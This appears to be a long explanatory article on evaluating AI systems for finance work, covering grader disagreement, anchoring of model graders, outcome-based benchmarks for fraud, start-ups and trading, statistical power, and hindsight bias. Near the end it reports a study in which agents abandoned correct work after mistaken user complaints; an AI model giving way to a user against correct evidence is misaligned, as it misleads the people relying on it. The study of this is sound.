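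Different people also graded the two kinds of work. A finance expert graded the human spreadsheets. Annotators who knew financial data but had mostly built templates graded the models' spreadsheets, and an analyst checked their grades. If one side graded a few points more strictly, correcting for that could remove most of the 6.3-point gap or double it. A fairer design would remove the names, mix the files and give them all to the same graders.

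The reviewers also judged whether each spreadsheet would take longer to repair than to rebuild. They would have rebuilt one of the experts' ten, two of GPT-5.4's and six of Claude Opus 4.6's. These judgments are a better guide than the scores to how much time a model would save.

The rubrics also have a gate that gives a zero to work that uses the wrong filing or mixes up fiscal periods. But none of the 30 published scores is zero, even though the results table has a color for work that failed the gate, so the averages seem to ignore the gate. Changing one spreadsheet's score from 70 to zero would lower a ten-task average by seven points, more than the gap between the experts and GPT-5.4.

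The researchers then tried Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a grader. When it had only a short general guide to scoring from 0 to 100, its scores correlated with the human graders' at 0.20. With the detailed rubrics, the correlation rose to 0.63. Someone without financial expertise had written the short guide, so the improvement may come from expert knowledge as well as from detail.

Even with the rubrics, Sonnet graded too generously. It gave GPT-5.4 an average of 87.5% across all 25 tasks, while human graders gave the model 70.9% on the ten tasks they graded. Comparing 87.5% with the experts' own score of 77.2% would lead to the wrong conclusion that GPT-5.4 had outperformed them.

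### Better work or a different grader

A development team that grades each new version of its system needs to know whether a higher score means better work or a change in the grading. Gibert, Despujols and Rochet studied this problem in *Better Deck or Different Judge?* (2026) while building a system that writes bankers' presentations, such as credit reviews and financing pitches. They improved the system over eight rounds, mostly by fixing defects that model graders had identified in 17 test presentations.

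They twice had Claude Opus grade an identical set of presentations a second time. The average score rose by 2.0 points out of 100 in one case and 1.1 in the other, and single presentations moved much more. The differences between the first and second grades had a standard deviation of 4.05 points, which gives

smallest change that stands out from noise = 1.96 × 4.05 = 7.9 points

for one presentation. For an average of 17, the figure would be 7.9 ÷ √17, or 1.9 points, if the errors were independent. They were not, because presentations that Opus graded in the same session tended to move together. In one repeat, the five credit presentations gained 5.6 points on average while the four on mergers and acquisitions lost 0.5. Gibert and colleagues therefore put the figure at 3.2 points, though with only two repeats this is a rough estimate.

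The average rose from 63.3 to 76.8 over the first four rounds, far more than the noise. After that, it changed by at most 1.8 points between consecutive graded rounds, so the later work may have made no difference that Opus could detect.

Changing the grader affected scores more than most rounds of development did. Claude Sonnet scored the round-five presentations 11.8 points higher than Opus did. Five days later, Sonnet graded the same files again and scored them 13 points lower than before. Gibert and colleagues could not find the cause, although the settings, the tools or the version of Sonnet may have changed. Recording only "graded by Claude Sonnet" is therefore not enough for anyone to reproduce the scores.

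Eight graders from six model families then compared the first round with the seventh. All eight scored the later presentations higher, by 5.6 to 13.9 points. Most of these graders had played no part in guiding the changes, which is good evidence that the presentations didn't improve only by Opus's standards. But the graders could still share a bias toward a certain kind of presentation, and there were no bankers' ratings to check them against.

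The graders agreed much less about how good the final presentations were. Sonnet gave them an average of 75.5, and Qwen3.8-27B gave them 93.4. Three graders would have sent 9 or 10 of the 17 to a client unchanged, while three others would have sent none. In the first round, differences between presentations explained 59% of the variation in scores, and differences between graders explained 23%. As the presentations became more uniform, their share fell to 14% by the seventh round, and the graders' share rose to 59%.

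A team can guard against changes in grading standards by regrading the old version whenever it grades a new one. Suppose version 1 scored 75 in June and version 2 scores 79 in September. If the September grader gives version 1 a 78, the improvement shrinks from four points to one, which is too small to distinguish from noise. The grader should see both versions in the same sessions, in random order and without labels. Gibert and colleagues also recommend comparing the text alone, because attractive slides can raise a score, and checking whether longer documents score higher.

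### Hiding earlier scores from the grader

Regrading gives an independent opinion only if the grader doesn't see the first score. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models grade 20 short texts from 0 to 5, with a pass mark of 4. In some runs, they told the models that the text was a revision and gave them an attempt number and an earlier score. The earlier score was actually a random number below 4, and the text was the same every time.

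Seven of the eight graders gave lower marks when given this information. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's marks fell by an average of 0.71 and its pass rate by 22 percentage points. GPT-4.1's marks fell by an average of 0.41 and its pass rate by 14 points. The effect on the other five was smaller, and on some barely measurable. In a closer look at GPT-4.1 on one text, an earlier score of 1.0 had about the same effect as one of 3.9, so simply showing the grader that the work had failed before may have been enough to lower the marks.

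Showing a model an earlier label can make it less likely to correct an error. Kapetanovic and colleagues had GPT-4.1 classify 222 marketing messages that another model had put in the wrong compliance category. It corrected 21.6% of them when it didn't see the wrong label, but only 11.3% when it did.

Instructions did not reliably stop graders from being influenced by an earlier score. GPT-4.1's mark for one summary fell by 0.43 when it was shown an earlier score, by 0.63 when it was also told to reason step by step, and by 0.46 when it was instead told to ignore the earlier score. But a similar warning prevented an accuracy loss of about eight points on marketing messages whose original label had been right.

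These graders are older models and none of the texts was a financial analysis, so the effect on current graders may differ in size. But removing the earlier score is easy. When an analyst or an agent revises a deal memo, the new version should go to a fresh session without the old marks or comments, and without the word "revised" in the file name.

### When human graders share an error

High agreement with human graders doesn't prove that a model grader is right, because the humans may all have missed the same thing. In another part of the BankerToolBench study, bankers compared pairs of AI outputs and chose the better one. When Lau and colleagues questioned them afterward, many admitted that they hadn't checked whether the key figures in a spreadsheet were formulas or fixed numbers. Investment bankers consider formulas essential for these figures.

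Suppose two bankers mark 100 spreadsheets and both wrongly pass ten that contain fixed numbers. Grader A agrees with the bankers on all 100. Grader B notices the fixed numbers and fails those ten, so it agrees on only 90. An author who chooses by agreement will pick grader A, which is worse. A third banker who settles disagreements can't help, because the first two never disagreed about those ten spreadsheets.

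Planting errors can reveal such blind spots. The author takes a spreadsheet that several experts have checked, replaces some formulas with fixed numbers, uses one figure from the wrong year and leaves out a loan. Human and model graders then mark the altered file without knowing what has changed. The author should also include some unaltered files to see how often the graders report errors that aren't there. Gibert and colleagues recommend a similar test of their system's automatic checks before anyone relies on them.

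Planting errors to test graders works only where there is a definite answer. Whether 3% growth is too optimistic, for example, is a matter of judgment. Graders who trained at similar banks may all find the same assumption normal, and graders who know how a deal turned out may all be influenced by hindsight. For disputed criteria, the author can recruit reviewers with different interests, such as a lender and an investor who bets on falling share prices, and see which marks change.

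## Using later events as the answer

Human and model graders can miss the same things, but later events, such as whether a borrower keeps up payments, don't depend on what graders believe.

Later events work best as an answer key when they can be defined clearly, happen soon after the judgment, and are recorded for every case, including those the decision-maker turned down. The decision should also have little effect on the event. A forecast of whether a listed company's profit will rise next year meets these conditions, while a recommendation to buy the company fails most of them. Even events that meet all the conditions test only how well a model predicts, which is one part of deciding whether to lend or invest.

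### Fraud and earnings in Japanese filings

Sugiura, Ishida and colleagues (2025), in *EDINET-Bench*, made outcome labels from ten years of annual reports by listed Japanese companies. To find frauds, they collected 6,712 amended reports, which state why the company corrected the original. Claude 3.7 Sonnet read these reasons and flagged 668 reports as involving fraud. The researchers then read the reasons in all 668 and judged that fewer than 5% were unrelated to fraud. For the non-fraud class, they picked 700 companies at random and took one report from each, leaving out any they had identified as fraudulent. After parsing errors removed some files, 1,089 reports remained, 224 of them for testing.

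The main score is ROC-AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher fraud probability to a random fraudulent report than to a random honest one. Guessing scores 0.5. Given the financial statements and the text of the report, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.73 and GPT-5, the newest model in the test, scored 0.67. The researchers also trained a random forest, a standard statistical method, on the other 865 reports. It scored 0.75 using only summary figures.

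*Staged Continual Adaptation of Multimodal Foundation Models for Japanese Financial Documents* (October 2026) reported that a much smaller model trained on such documents scored 0.614 in its best run from the financial statements alone, close to GPT-5's 0.62 with the same input. But the model averaged only 0.547 over three runs, so the best run's near match with GPT-5 was mostly luck.

The earnings label records whether a company's profit rose or fell in the following year. GPT-5 had the highest ROC-AUC, at 0.65. GPT-4o scored 0.41, which is worse than guessing (0.5), so reversing its forecasts would have given 0.59. Its low score may be because its forecasts extended recent trends in years when many companies rebounded. Profit rose in 54% of the training cases, which mostly predate 2020, and in 65% of the later test cases. A benchmark that reported plain accuracy would therefore have given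 65% to a model that always answered "up", crediting it for the state of the economy. The same model would have a ROC-AUC of only 0.5.

### Frauds that nobody found

EDINET-Bench treats a report as honest if the researchers found no fraud-related amendment to it. Some of these reports may contain undiscovered fraud, especially recent ones, which investigators have had less time to examine. A model that correctly flags this fraud is marked wrong.

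Suppose a model's true ROC-AUC is 0.80, but 10% of the reports labeled honest hide frauds that the model rates as highly as the known ones. The model would score 0.50 when comparing known frauds with hidden ones, so its measured ROC-AUC would be 90% × 0.80 + 10% × 0.50 = 0.77. That loss is small, and it would affect all good models similarly.

The problem is more serious if the frauds that come to light differ from those that stay hidden. A simple statistical model in the study tended to classify large companies as honest, and some language models treated a well-known audit firm as a reassuring sign. Large companies may commit less fraud, or they may be better at hiding it. The labels can't distinguish these explanations, so a high score partly measures skill at predicting which companies get caught.

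The mix of cases also matters. About half of the test reports are fraudulent, whereas the 668 flagged reports equal about 1.6% of all annual reports in the period. If a detector caught 70% of frauds and wrongly flagged 30% of honest reports, 74% of its flags in the test set would be right. At the 1.6% rate, fewer than 4% of its flags would be right, and an auditor would investigate about 26 honest reports for every fraudulent one.

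*AuditFraudBench* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) takes its fraud labels for US companies from enforcement releases by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator. A regulator's finding is stronger evidence than a company's own amendment, but findings exist only for the cases the regulator chose to pursue.

The benchmark also shows why test designers should check what information the model receives. In one task, the model sees both the original and the corrected figures and must judge whether management's explanation of the company's results was misleading. In another, it classifies a description of the misconduct. Both test whether a model understands a fraud that someone else has already exposed. Only the task that gives the model just management's original text resembles fraud detection.

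### What counts as a successful start-up

In *VCBench*, Chen, Ternasky and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict which founders would succeed, using 9,000 anonymized profiles of the founders' education and earlier careers. Most of the companies started in the United States between 2010 and 2018. A founder counts as successful if the company sold or went public at a valuation above $500 million, or raised more than $500 million. A founder counts as unsuccessful if the company began with $100,000 to $4 million in funding and had no sale, listing or substantial further funding within eight years.

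These definitions don't match what an investor would call success. A company that raised $600 million and then went bankrupt passes, although its investors may have lost everything. A company that sold for $300 million fits neither definition, even if the sale was an excellent result for an investor. Someone who paid $1 million for 10% of the company, and whose stake later share issues cut to 5%, would receive $15 million.

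The eight-year limit also penalizes younger companies. A company founded in 2018 was at most seven full years old when the benchmark appeared in September 2025, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that companies founded later are more likely to count as failures. An author who uses a threshold should repeat the scoring with other thresholds, such as $100 million and $1 billion, to see whether the ranking changes.

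The benchmark combines precision (the share of chosen founders who succeeded) and recall (the share of successful founders whom the model chose) into one score that favors precision:

F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall ÷ (0.25 × precision + recall)

| Model | F0.5 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25.1% | 29.1% | 16.2% |
| o3 | 20.9% | 42.4% | 7.0% |
| GPT-5 | 16.2% | 53.7% | 4.3% |
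| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 12.6% | 69.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 11.8% | 59.1% | 3.0% |

Four other models scored between 19.4% and 22.1%. GPT-4o came first largely because it picked more founders than GPT-5, although GPT-5's picks succeeded nearly twice as often. DeepSeek-V3 had the highest precision, but the detailed results imply that it picked only 42 of the 9,000 founders, 24 of whom succeeded. A rough 95% confidence interval for its precision is 42% to 72%, so its picks may be no better than GPT-5's.

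These figures are even harder to compare with human investors' results. Successes make up 9% of the benchmark but only 1.9% of real start-ups at this stage. About 5.6% of leading venture capital firms' picks succeed, which is 2.9 times the real rate, while GPT-4o's picks succeed at 3.2 times the benchmark's rate. If GPT-4o made errors at the same rates among real start-ups, about 7.4% of its picks would succeed, still more than the leading firms'. But the benchmark seems to leave out middling companies, which are the hardest to tell from great ones, and investors can choose only among the deals they are offered. Models may also recognize some founders, since o3's F0.5 score rose to 39.6% when the profiles kept more identifying detail.

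Language models still led the public leaderboard in May 2026, according to *Predicting Founder Success Without an LLM* (2026), which aimed to close most of the gap with a simple tree-based model. Any outcome-based test should include a comparison with a simple model, because without one the random forest's lead in the Japanese fraud test would have gone unnoticed.

### Rejected deals and the effect of the investment

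Venture capital funding makes a start-up more likely to succeed. If funding raises the chance of survival from 40% to 60%, an analyst who funds start-ups at random will seem to have a talent for finding survivors.

For this reason, Vismara, Latifi and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-powered venture screening*, judged an AI agent mainly by how neatly it sorted start-ups into groups, rather than by the start-ups' success. They tested it on 61,814 start-ups from the files of Freigeist, a German venture capital firm. On one measure of neatness, the agent scored 0.35 and the firm's analysts scored 0.37. But a neat group of bad start-ups would score just as well, so the measure is weak evidence of investment judgment.

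They used outcomes only as a check, on 9,911 start-ups that Freigeist screened in late 2023. By April 2025, start-ups that the agent or an analyst had selected differed from the others as follows, after adjusting for size, industry and country:

| Selected by | Odds of surviving | Odds of raising money |
|---|---|---|
| Human analysts | 1.2 times | 2.0 times |
| AI agent | 1.9 times | 1.5 times |

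The analysts' better result on funding may partly reflect their own influence, since Freigeist could invest in the start-ups they liked. A company counted as surviving if its website responded normally to an automated request. But a site can stay online for years after the company fails, and a healthy company's server may block the request. Even with perfect data, 18 months is a short time to judge a start-up.

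Vismara and colleagues also point out that their data don't show which start-ups sought money and were refused. Lenders have a similar problem. Suppose a bank approves 800 of 1,000 loan applicants. A model also approves 800, but replaces 100 of the bank's choices with 100 applicants the bank rejected. Of the 100 applicants the model dropped, 15 defaulted. The model did better than the bank only if fewer than 15 of the 100 it added would have defaulted, and nobody knows how many would have, because they never got loans.

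The author can report the result under several assumptions about how many of the 100 would have defaulted. If 3 would have, the model's default rate is 3.5%, well below the bank's 5%, but if 30 would have, it is 6.9%. A bank can get real evidence by approving a small random share of the applicants it would normally reject, though this will lead to some extra defaults.

### Profits over a few months

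*Herculean* (Peng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in five agent frameworks, the software through which a model uses tools and keeps track of its work. In the trading task, each of the 30 combinations decided every day whether to buy, sell or hold Microsoft, Tesla, Apple and Nvidia stock. "Sell" meant betting that the price would fall, and "hold" meant taking no position. The researchers replayed the market from January to March 2026, chose the three combinations with the best risk-adjusted returns, and ran them live in August and September.

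| Average return over the four stocks | January–March | August–September |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the stocks and keeping them | −14.3% | +11.3% |
| OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 | +3.6% | +0.1% |
| Claude Code with GPT-5.4 | +3.4% | +0.7% |
| OpenClaw with DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +1.0% | −5.8% |

All three agents beat the market comfortably in the first period and trailed it on every stock in the second. An agent that answered "hold" every day would have earned nothing in either period, so it would have beaten the market by 14 points in the first and trailed it by 11 in the second. Both comparisons with the market therefore depend more on the direction of prices than on the agents' knowledge.

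The agents' decisions are more informative than their profits. The agents mostly followed recent prices. Their trades correlated at about 0.3 with each stock's movement over the previous five days, and slightly negatively with its movement the next day.

In Herculean's auditing task, an agent must find a figure that a company reported and recalculate it from related figures in the filing, so the answer doesn't depend on later events. Claude Code with DeepSeek-V4-Pro did best, getting 54.7% of the 67 cases right. An older model, DeepSeek-V3.2, scored from 15.9% to 46.8% depending on the framework. Scores for most combinations of model and framework varied by only a few points between repeated runs, so the 67 checkable cases separated the systems more clearly than a quarter of trading did.

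### Scoring a probability

Yes-or-no answers don't show how confident a model is. An evaluator can instead ask for a probability and grade it with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't.

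The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating its real belief. If the true probability is p and the forecast is q, then

expected score = p × (1 − q)² + (1 − p) × q² = p × (1 − p) + (q − p)²

The term p × (1 − p) is uncertainty that no forecaster can remove, and (q − p)² is the added penalty for stating a probability q other than p. If the true probability is 70%, the average penalty is 0.21 for an honest forecast of 70%, 0.25 for a forecast of 50%, and 0.30 for a forecast of 100%. If the penalty were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome instead of its square, the 70% forecast would average 0.42 and the 100% forecast 0.30, so forecasters would score better by exaggerating.

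Brier scores can look good for rare events even when a model has little skill. If 5% of loans default, a model that predicts a 5% chance of default for every loan scores 0.0475, even though it doesn't distinguish good borrowers from bad. An evaluation should therefore report the improvement over that baseline, which is about 7% for a model that scores 0.0440.

ROC-AUC doesn't measure calibration, because it uses only the order of the forecasts. Halving every predicted probability of default leaves the score unchanged, but a lender who set interest rates using the halved probabilities would lose money.

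### How many decisions it takes

Suppose a model picks the right direction 55% of the time, which would be valuable in many markets. To tell it from a coin toss, an author needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 ÷ 0.05² = 784

independent decisions. The 1.96 limits the chance of mistaking luck for skill to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real 55% hit rate. The 0.25 is the variance of a coin toss, and the 0.05 is the difference to be detected. An investor who makes 20 decisions a year would need 39 years. If the true rate is 52.5%, the number rises to 3,136.

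Herculean's replay had 244 daily decisions per combination. Even if those decisions were independent, that would be enough to reliably distinguish a hit rate from chance only if it was about 59% or higher. The effective sample is smaller than 244, because technology stocks tend to move together and an agent often repeats the previous day's decision.

Investors usually judge a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, the average yearly return above that of cash, divided by the standard deviation of the yearly returns. The t-statistic, which measures how far a result stands out from chance, is roughly

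t = Sharpe ratio × √(number of years)

The usual threshold for statistical significance is a t-statistic of 1.96. A strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5, which many fund managers would be glad to have, has an expected t-statistic of 1.96 after (1.96 ÷ 0.5)² = 15.4 years. It would still fall short about half the time, and it would need about 31 years to have an 80% chance of passing. The best average Sharpe ratio in the Herculean replay was 0.7. Over 61 trading days, a strategy with that ratio has an expected t-statistic of 0.34.

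Testing many systems makes luck harder to rule out. If 30 agents had no skill and their results were independent, there would be a 53% chance that at least one passed the threshold with a profit. The live run is a fairer test of the three winners because Peng and colleagues chose them before it began, but two months is far too short to show whether they have skill.

### When outcomes should decide the score

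Evaluators should score an AI against later outcomes when the task is to forecast a well-defined event and they have hundreds of independent cases. Loan defaults within a year and the direction of next year's profit both qualify, provided that few outcomes are missing or the evaluators can estimate the missing ones. They should fix the event, deadline, threshold and comparison before seeing any results. They can also score against fraud findings if they describe the test as one of finding frauds that come to light.

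For credit memos and start-up recommendations, outcomes usually work better as a check on an expert rubric than as the answer itself. An evaluator could compare default rates for the loans behind the highest-marked and lowest-marked memos. If the rates are 5% and 10%, detecting the difference reliably takes about 430 loans in each group, and smaller checks will often miss it. In Herculean's task of writing weekly stock reports, for example, reports with higher marks did not lead to better returns. But the test covered only three months of prices, too few to tell whether the marks were useless or the returns were mostly noise.

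Outcomes should not count toward the score when there are only a few large, unusual decisions, or when acting on the advice changes what happens. Deciding how much to offer for a company is one such case, because the sellers' reply, the financing and the new owner's later choices all affect the result. Graders should not see these outcomes either, because they tend to mark a decision more harshly once they know it ended badly.

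## Keeping hindsight out of answer keys and grades

Hiding the outcome from graders does little good if the people who chose the cases and wrote the rubric already knew it. They may show hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable after learning how it turned out. Graders who know the outcome may show outcome bias, the tendency to rate a decision by its result instead of by what the decision-maker knew at the time.

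### How outcomes get into a test

Test authors often choose famous failures because these are well documented and seem to teach a lesson. Failures are then far more common in the test than in practice, as in the Japanese fraud benchmark, and a model that rejects nearly everything looks better than it should. Authors can avoid this by selecting cases using only facts available at the time, for example by taking every application above $10 million in one quarter.

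The choice of documents can reveal the outcome even when every document predates the cutoff. In *Frontier Autolab*, a simulation in which language models run companies through fifty years of technological change, the briefing for 1990 contained only facts from before that year, but it prominently featured the 1989 hypertext proposal at the physics laboratory CERN that led to the World Wide Web. *Frontier Autolab* (2026) treats this as a leak because whoever selects the facts already knows which of them will matter. A data room has the same problem if its author keeps the one email about a customer's late payments and cuts 200 routine ones.

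A rubric's list of warning signs is especially easy to contaminate. Suppose a bank studies a bankrupt borrower and notices that the borrower's customers had been paying later and later. The bank's rubric for credit memos then gives ten points for flagging slow payment. To find out how much the sign is worth, the bank also has to look at borrowers that survived. Suppose 60 of 1,000 borrowers defaulted, and the sign appeared at 60% of those and 40% of the rest:

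| | Defaulted | Repaid | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-paying customers | 36 | 376 | 8.7% |
| No slow-paying customers | 24 | 564 | 4.1% |
| All borrowers | 60 | 940 | 6.0% |

Slow payments are worth mentioning, but more than nine in ten of the borrowers that paid slowly repaid their loans. A memo that noted the slow payments and still recommended lending could be sound.

The wording of a criterion sometimes shows that its author knew the outcome. *BAIT* (2026), a benchmark on cognitive bias in news articles, lists typical signals of hindsight, such as "it was inevitable", "they should have known", and early warnings cited without mentioning the uncertainty at the time. The criterion "Recognizes the clear signs of distress" has the same problem. "States that operating cash flow was negative in both years" is safer, because a grader can check it against the file.

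Some benchmarks deliberately score outcomes. *Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models* (2026) awards up to five points for reasoning and up to five for results, with profit making up 70% of the results score and the share of winning trades 30%. Two models that each earn four points for reasoning can finish at 8.5 and 5.5 if they earn 4.5 and 1.5 for results. Over a short period, most of that gap may be luck. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) argues that outcomes measure decision quality only under strong assumptions, for example that the decision-maker had enough information to learn the true probabilities.

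### What knowing the ending does to people

*Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, reported the founding experiment on hindsight. Students read a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, then estimated the probability of four possible endings. One group read no ending, and each of the others read a different one, presented as true. Students who read no ending gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who read that the British won gave it 57%. For a Gurkha victory, the figures were 21% and 38%. In a follow-up, Fischhoff asked students to answer as if they didn't know the ending, but their estimates still moved toward it.

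The ending also changed which facts in the account the students considered relevant. A rubric author who reads a data room after the company has failed is in the same position, and may believe that the important documents stood out all along.

In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Jonathan Baron and John Hershey reported five experiments on how people rate decisions. In one case, a physician decided to operate on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition, knowing that 8% of patients die from the operation. Participants rated the decision on a seven-point scale from clearly correct to inexcusable. They rated it higher when they read that the operation had succeeded than when they read that the man had died, although the risk was 8% in both versions. Those asked whether outcomes should affect such ratings said they should not, but outcomes affected their ratings anyway.

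In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski studied hindsight in judgments of legal liability. They asked some participants whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and 24% said yes. They told others that the city had not paid and a flood had followed, and 57% of that group found the city negligent. A judge's warning about hindsight made no significant difference.

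The study closest to finance, *Hindsight bias and outcome bias in judging directors' liability* (Strohmaier, Pluut and colleagues, 2020), reports two experiments with 1,729 participants in total. Legal professionals who knew that a company had gone bankrupt rated its director's actions more negatively than those who didn't know, and considered the bankruptcy more foreseeable. The paper also cites a review of earlier studies that found no difference between experts and other people in how much hindsight affected them.

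Hindsight does not always bias professionals, however. In one experiment, judges ignored what a police search had turned up when they decided whether the police had had good reason to search. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* quotes an assessment of the evidence on judges and negligence as "sparse and mixed", in contrast to the clear results for students and jurors. A test author therefore can't assume that experienced graders are immune to hindsight bias, or that they all share it.

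### How courts judge decisions as of their date

The judge in a lawsuit over a failed business decision knows from the start how the decision turned out. US courts deal with this mainly through the business judgment rule, which presumes that directors acted in good faith, on adequate information, and in what they believed was the company's interest. The judge does not ask whether the decision was wise unless the plaintiff overcomes that presumption, for example by showing a conflict of interest or gross negligence in gathering information.

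Directors can lose under this rule even when the result looks good. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the directors of Trans Union agreed to sell the company for $55 a share when the shares traded at about $38. The Delaware Supreme Court still found them grossly negligent, because they approved the sale after a two-hour meeting without a study of what the company was worth.

Directors can also win in court after their company suffers large losses. When Citigroup lost billions of dollars on mortgage investments, stockholders sued its directors for ignoring public warnings about the housing market. In *In re Citigroup* (2009), the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed that claim, because signs of a worsening market did not show that the directors had acted in bad faith.

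The business judgment rule limits hindsight by having judges examine how a decision was made rather than whether it was a good one. This means it also protects poor decisions that were well documented. A bank choosing a model has to judge the recommendation as well as the process, because a memo can cite every document in the file and still recommend paying far too much. The rule also doesn't remove hindsight completely, because a judge who knows that a deal went wrong may be quicker to see a two-hour meeting as too short.

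Courts also reject claims of "fraud by hindsight". Judge Henry Friendly used the phrase in *Denny v. Barber* (1978), where a stockholder argued that a bank's earlier annual reports should have contained the bad news that appeared in later ones. Stockholders have to point to facts that made a statement misleading when the company made it. A test author can adopt the same standard by requiring a document dated before the information date to support each rubric criterion.

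It is less clear that the doctrine corrects anyone's bias. In *Fraud by Hindsight* (2004), Mitu Gulati, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Donald Langevoort examined the published opinions and concluded that judges mostly used the phrase to dispose of weak-looking cases early. A fixed valuation date does not keep hindsight out either, as Laster showed when he looked at Dell's later cost savings.

### What experiments on language models show

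Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, found that models do not react to outcomes as people do, so a test author cannot use human hindsight bias to predict the direction of a model's error. The experiment used 90 short descriptions of everyday situations, each with two possible outcomes. In some sessions, models estimated the probability of an outcome without knowing what had happened. In separate sessions, they learned that the outcome had happened and then estimated the probability they would have given it beforehand. Some of these prompts also instructed them to set the outcome aside.

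With that instruction, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash (at two reasoning settings) gave the outcome a slightly lower probability than they had in their original forecasts, the opposite of what Fischhoff found in students. Without the instruction, the reconstructed estimates were 3.9 percentage points higher for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 0.9 points higher for Gemini 3.8 Flash at its higher setting. The instruction may have made the models overcorrect, though Jhang points out that the models may have known the published test items and that the original forecasts were noisy.

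In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote borderline claims, such as requests for refunds or warranty repairs. They showed each one to a model with the written policy and three very similar past cases, and changed only the decisions recorded on the past cases. In one example, a guest wants a refund from Airbnb because the hot water runs out after ten minutes. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved the request in none of six attempts when the past cases were marked "deny", and in all six when the same cases were marked "approve".

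Across 65 requests, the change from "deny" to "approve" had the following effects:

| Model | Change in approval rate, percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +39.1 | 28.7 to 49.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +28.2 | 20.1 to 35.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +23.3 | 9.4 to 34.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +11.0 | 2.2 to 21.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | +3.8 | −3.1 to 10.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −3.1 | −7.7 to 1.9 |
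| Claude Opus 5.5 | −4.4 | −9.0 to 0.0 |

The largest Claude and GPT models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, showed no detectable pull toward the recorded decisions. But Yao and colleagues chose the requests because they were borderline for DeepSeek, which may have made the pull look larger in DeepSeek than in the other models. Telling DeepSeek not to rely on recorded decisions reduced the pull from 39.0 to 29.1 points, and telling it that the decisions might be wrong reduced the pull to 21.8.

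This matters for grading because authors often show a model grader some memos that people have already marked. If those people knew how the deals ended, their hindsight can affect the new marks. Examples can bias the grader even with the marks removed. When no decisions were shown, all six Claude and GPT models approved the borderline request less often next to cases that clearly deserved approval than next to cases that clearly deserved denial, with gaps of 13 to 41 points. A decent memo may similarly get a lower mark when it appears next to an excellent one.

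*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) came closer to testing outcome bias by varying the result of a decision while keeping the decision the same. The experiment had 256 invented tasks, each with two tools. Long records showed that one tool worked 80% to 93% of the time and the other 50% to 70%. After reading about a run in which the better tool had failed by chance, a model wrote a lesson for the future. A fresh session of the same model then read the lesson and the full record and chose a tool for the next run.

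With that lesson, 11 models chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time on average, compared with 0.4% when they read an irrelevant note instead. Qwen 3.8 Max did so 39.1% of the time, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. Most of the effect came from tasks whose records included no statement that failures were independent, where a recent failure could reasonably suggest a continuing fault. Lessons from lucky successes of the worse tool had almost no effect.

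Nakayashiki also tried two remedies. Asking the model to judge the decision only on what was known beforehand lowered the average to 7.5%. Giving the model the same instruction for successes and failures, and letting it answer that nothing needed to change, lowered the average to 3.1%. A bank that uses a model to draft rubric criteria from defaulted loans could apply the second remedy by including repaid loans, using the same instruction for both, and letting the model add no criteria.

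None of these three experiments used investment decisions, and there seems to be no published test in which model graders mark the same investment memo paired with opposite outcomes. The closest work in finance is on other biases. Harbert College of Business' *testing how ai makes investment related decisions* (2026) describes an experiment in which 48 models answered 25 investment questions and showed framing, anchoring, loss aversion and sunk-cost effects. CFA Institute's *Managing LLM Bias in Investing* (2026) reports that nine OpenAI models rated identical financial information differently depending on whether it was worded positively or negatively. Defining the bias in the prompt did little to reduce it, while presenting both the positive and negative views worked best.

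### Writing the key and grading without the ending

It is safest to write an answer key before anyone knows the outcome. The author sets a cutoff date for information, collects the documents that existed by then, and has experts record their conclusions, their reasons and the main risks. For the Dell committee's decision of February 5, 2013, the file could include management's forecast, BCG's forecasts and JPMorgan's valuations, but not the later profit shortfall, the court's valuation of $17.62 a share or the company's return to the stock market in 2018.

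An experiment on mistaken criticism suggests that the timing of a written judgment matters for models too. In *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, Bui (2026) had agents write down their main claims, the supporting checks and their confidence before reading a user's complaint. When the complaint was wrong, Gemini 3.8 Flash abandoned correct work in 12.7% of one set of code reviews without this record and in none with it. Writing the record after reading the complaint gave very little of the benefit. The method didn't help everywhere. On a small set of professional reports, Gemini 4.0 Argon's rate of abandoning correct work rose from zero to 6.7%. The experiment tested complaints rather than outcomes, but both can change how strong the earlier evidence seems.

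For an old deal, the author needs experts who don't know how it turned out. They might come from another country or industry, and work from a file without the company's name. Afterwards, the author should ask them which company they think it was and what happened to it, and set aside the work of anyone who recognized it.

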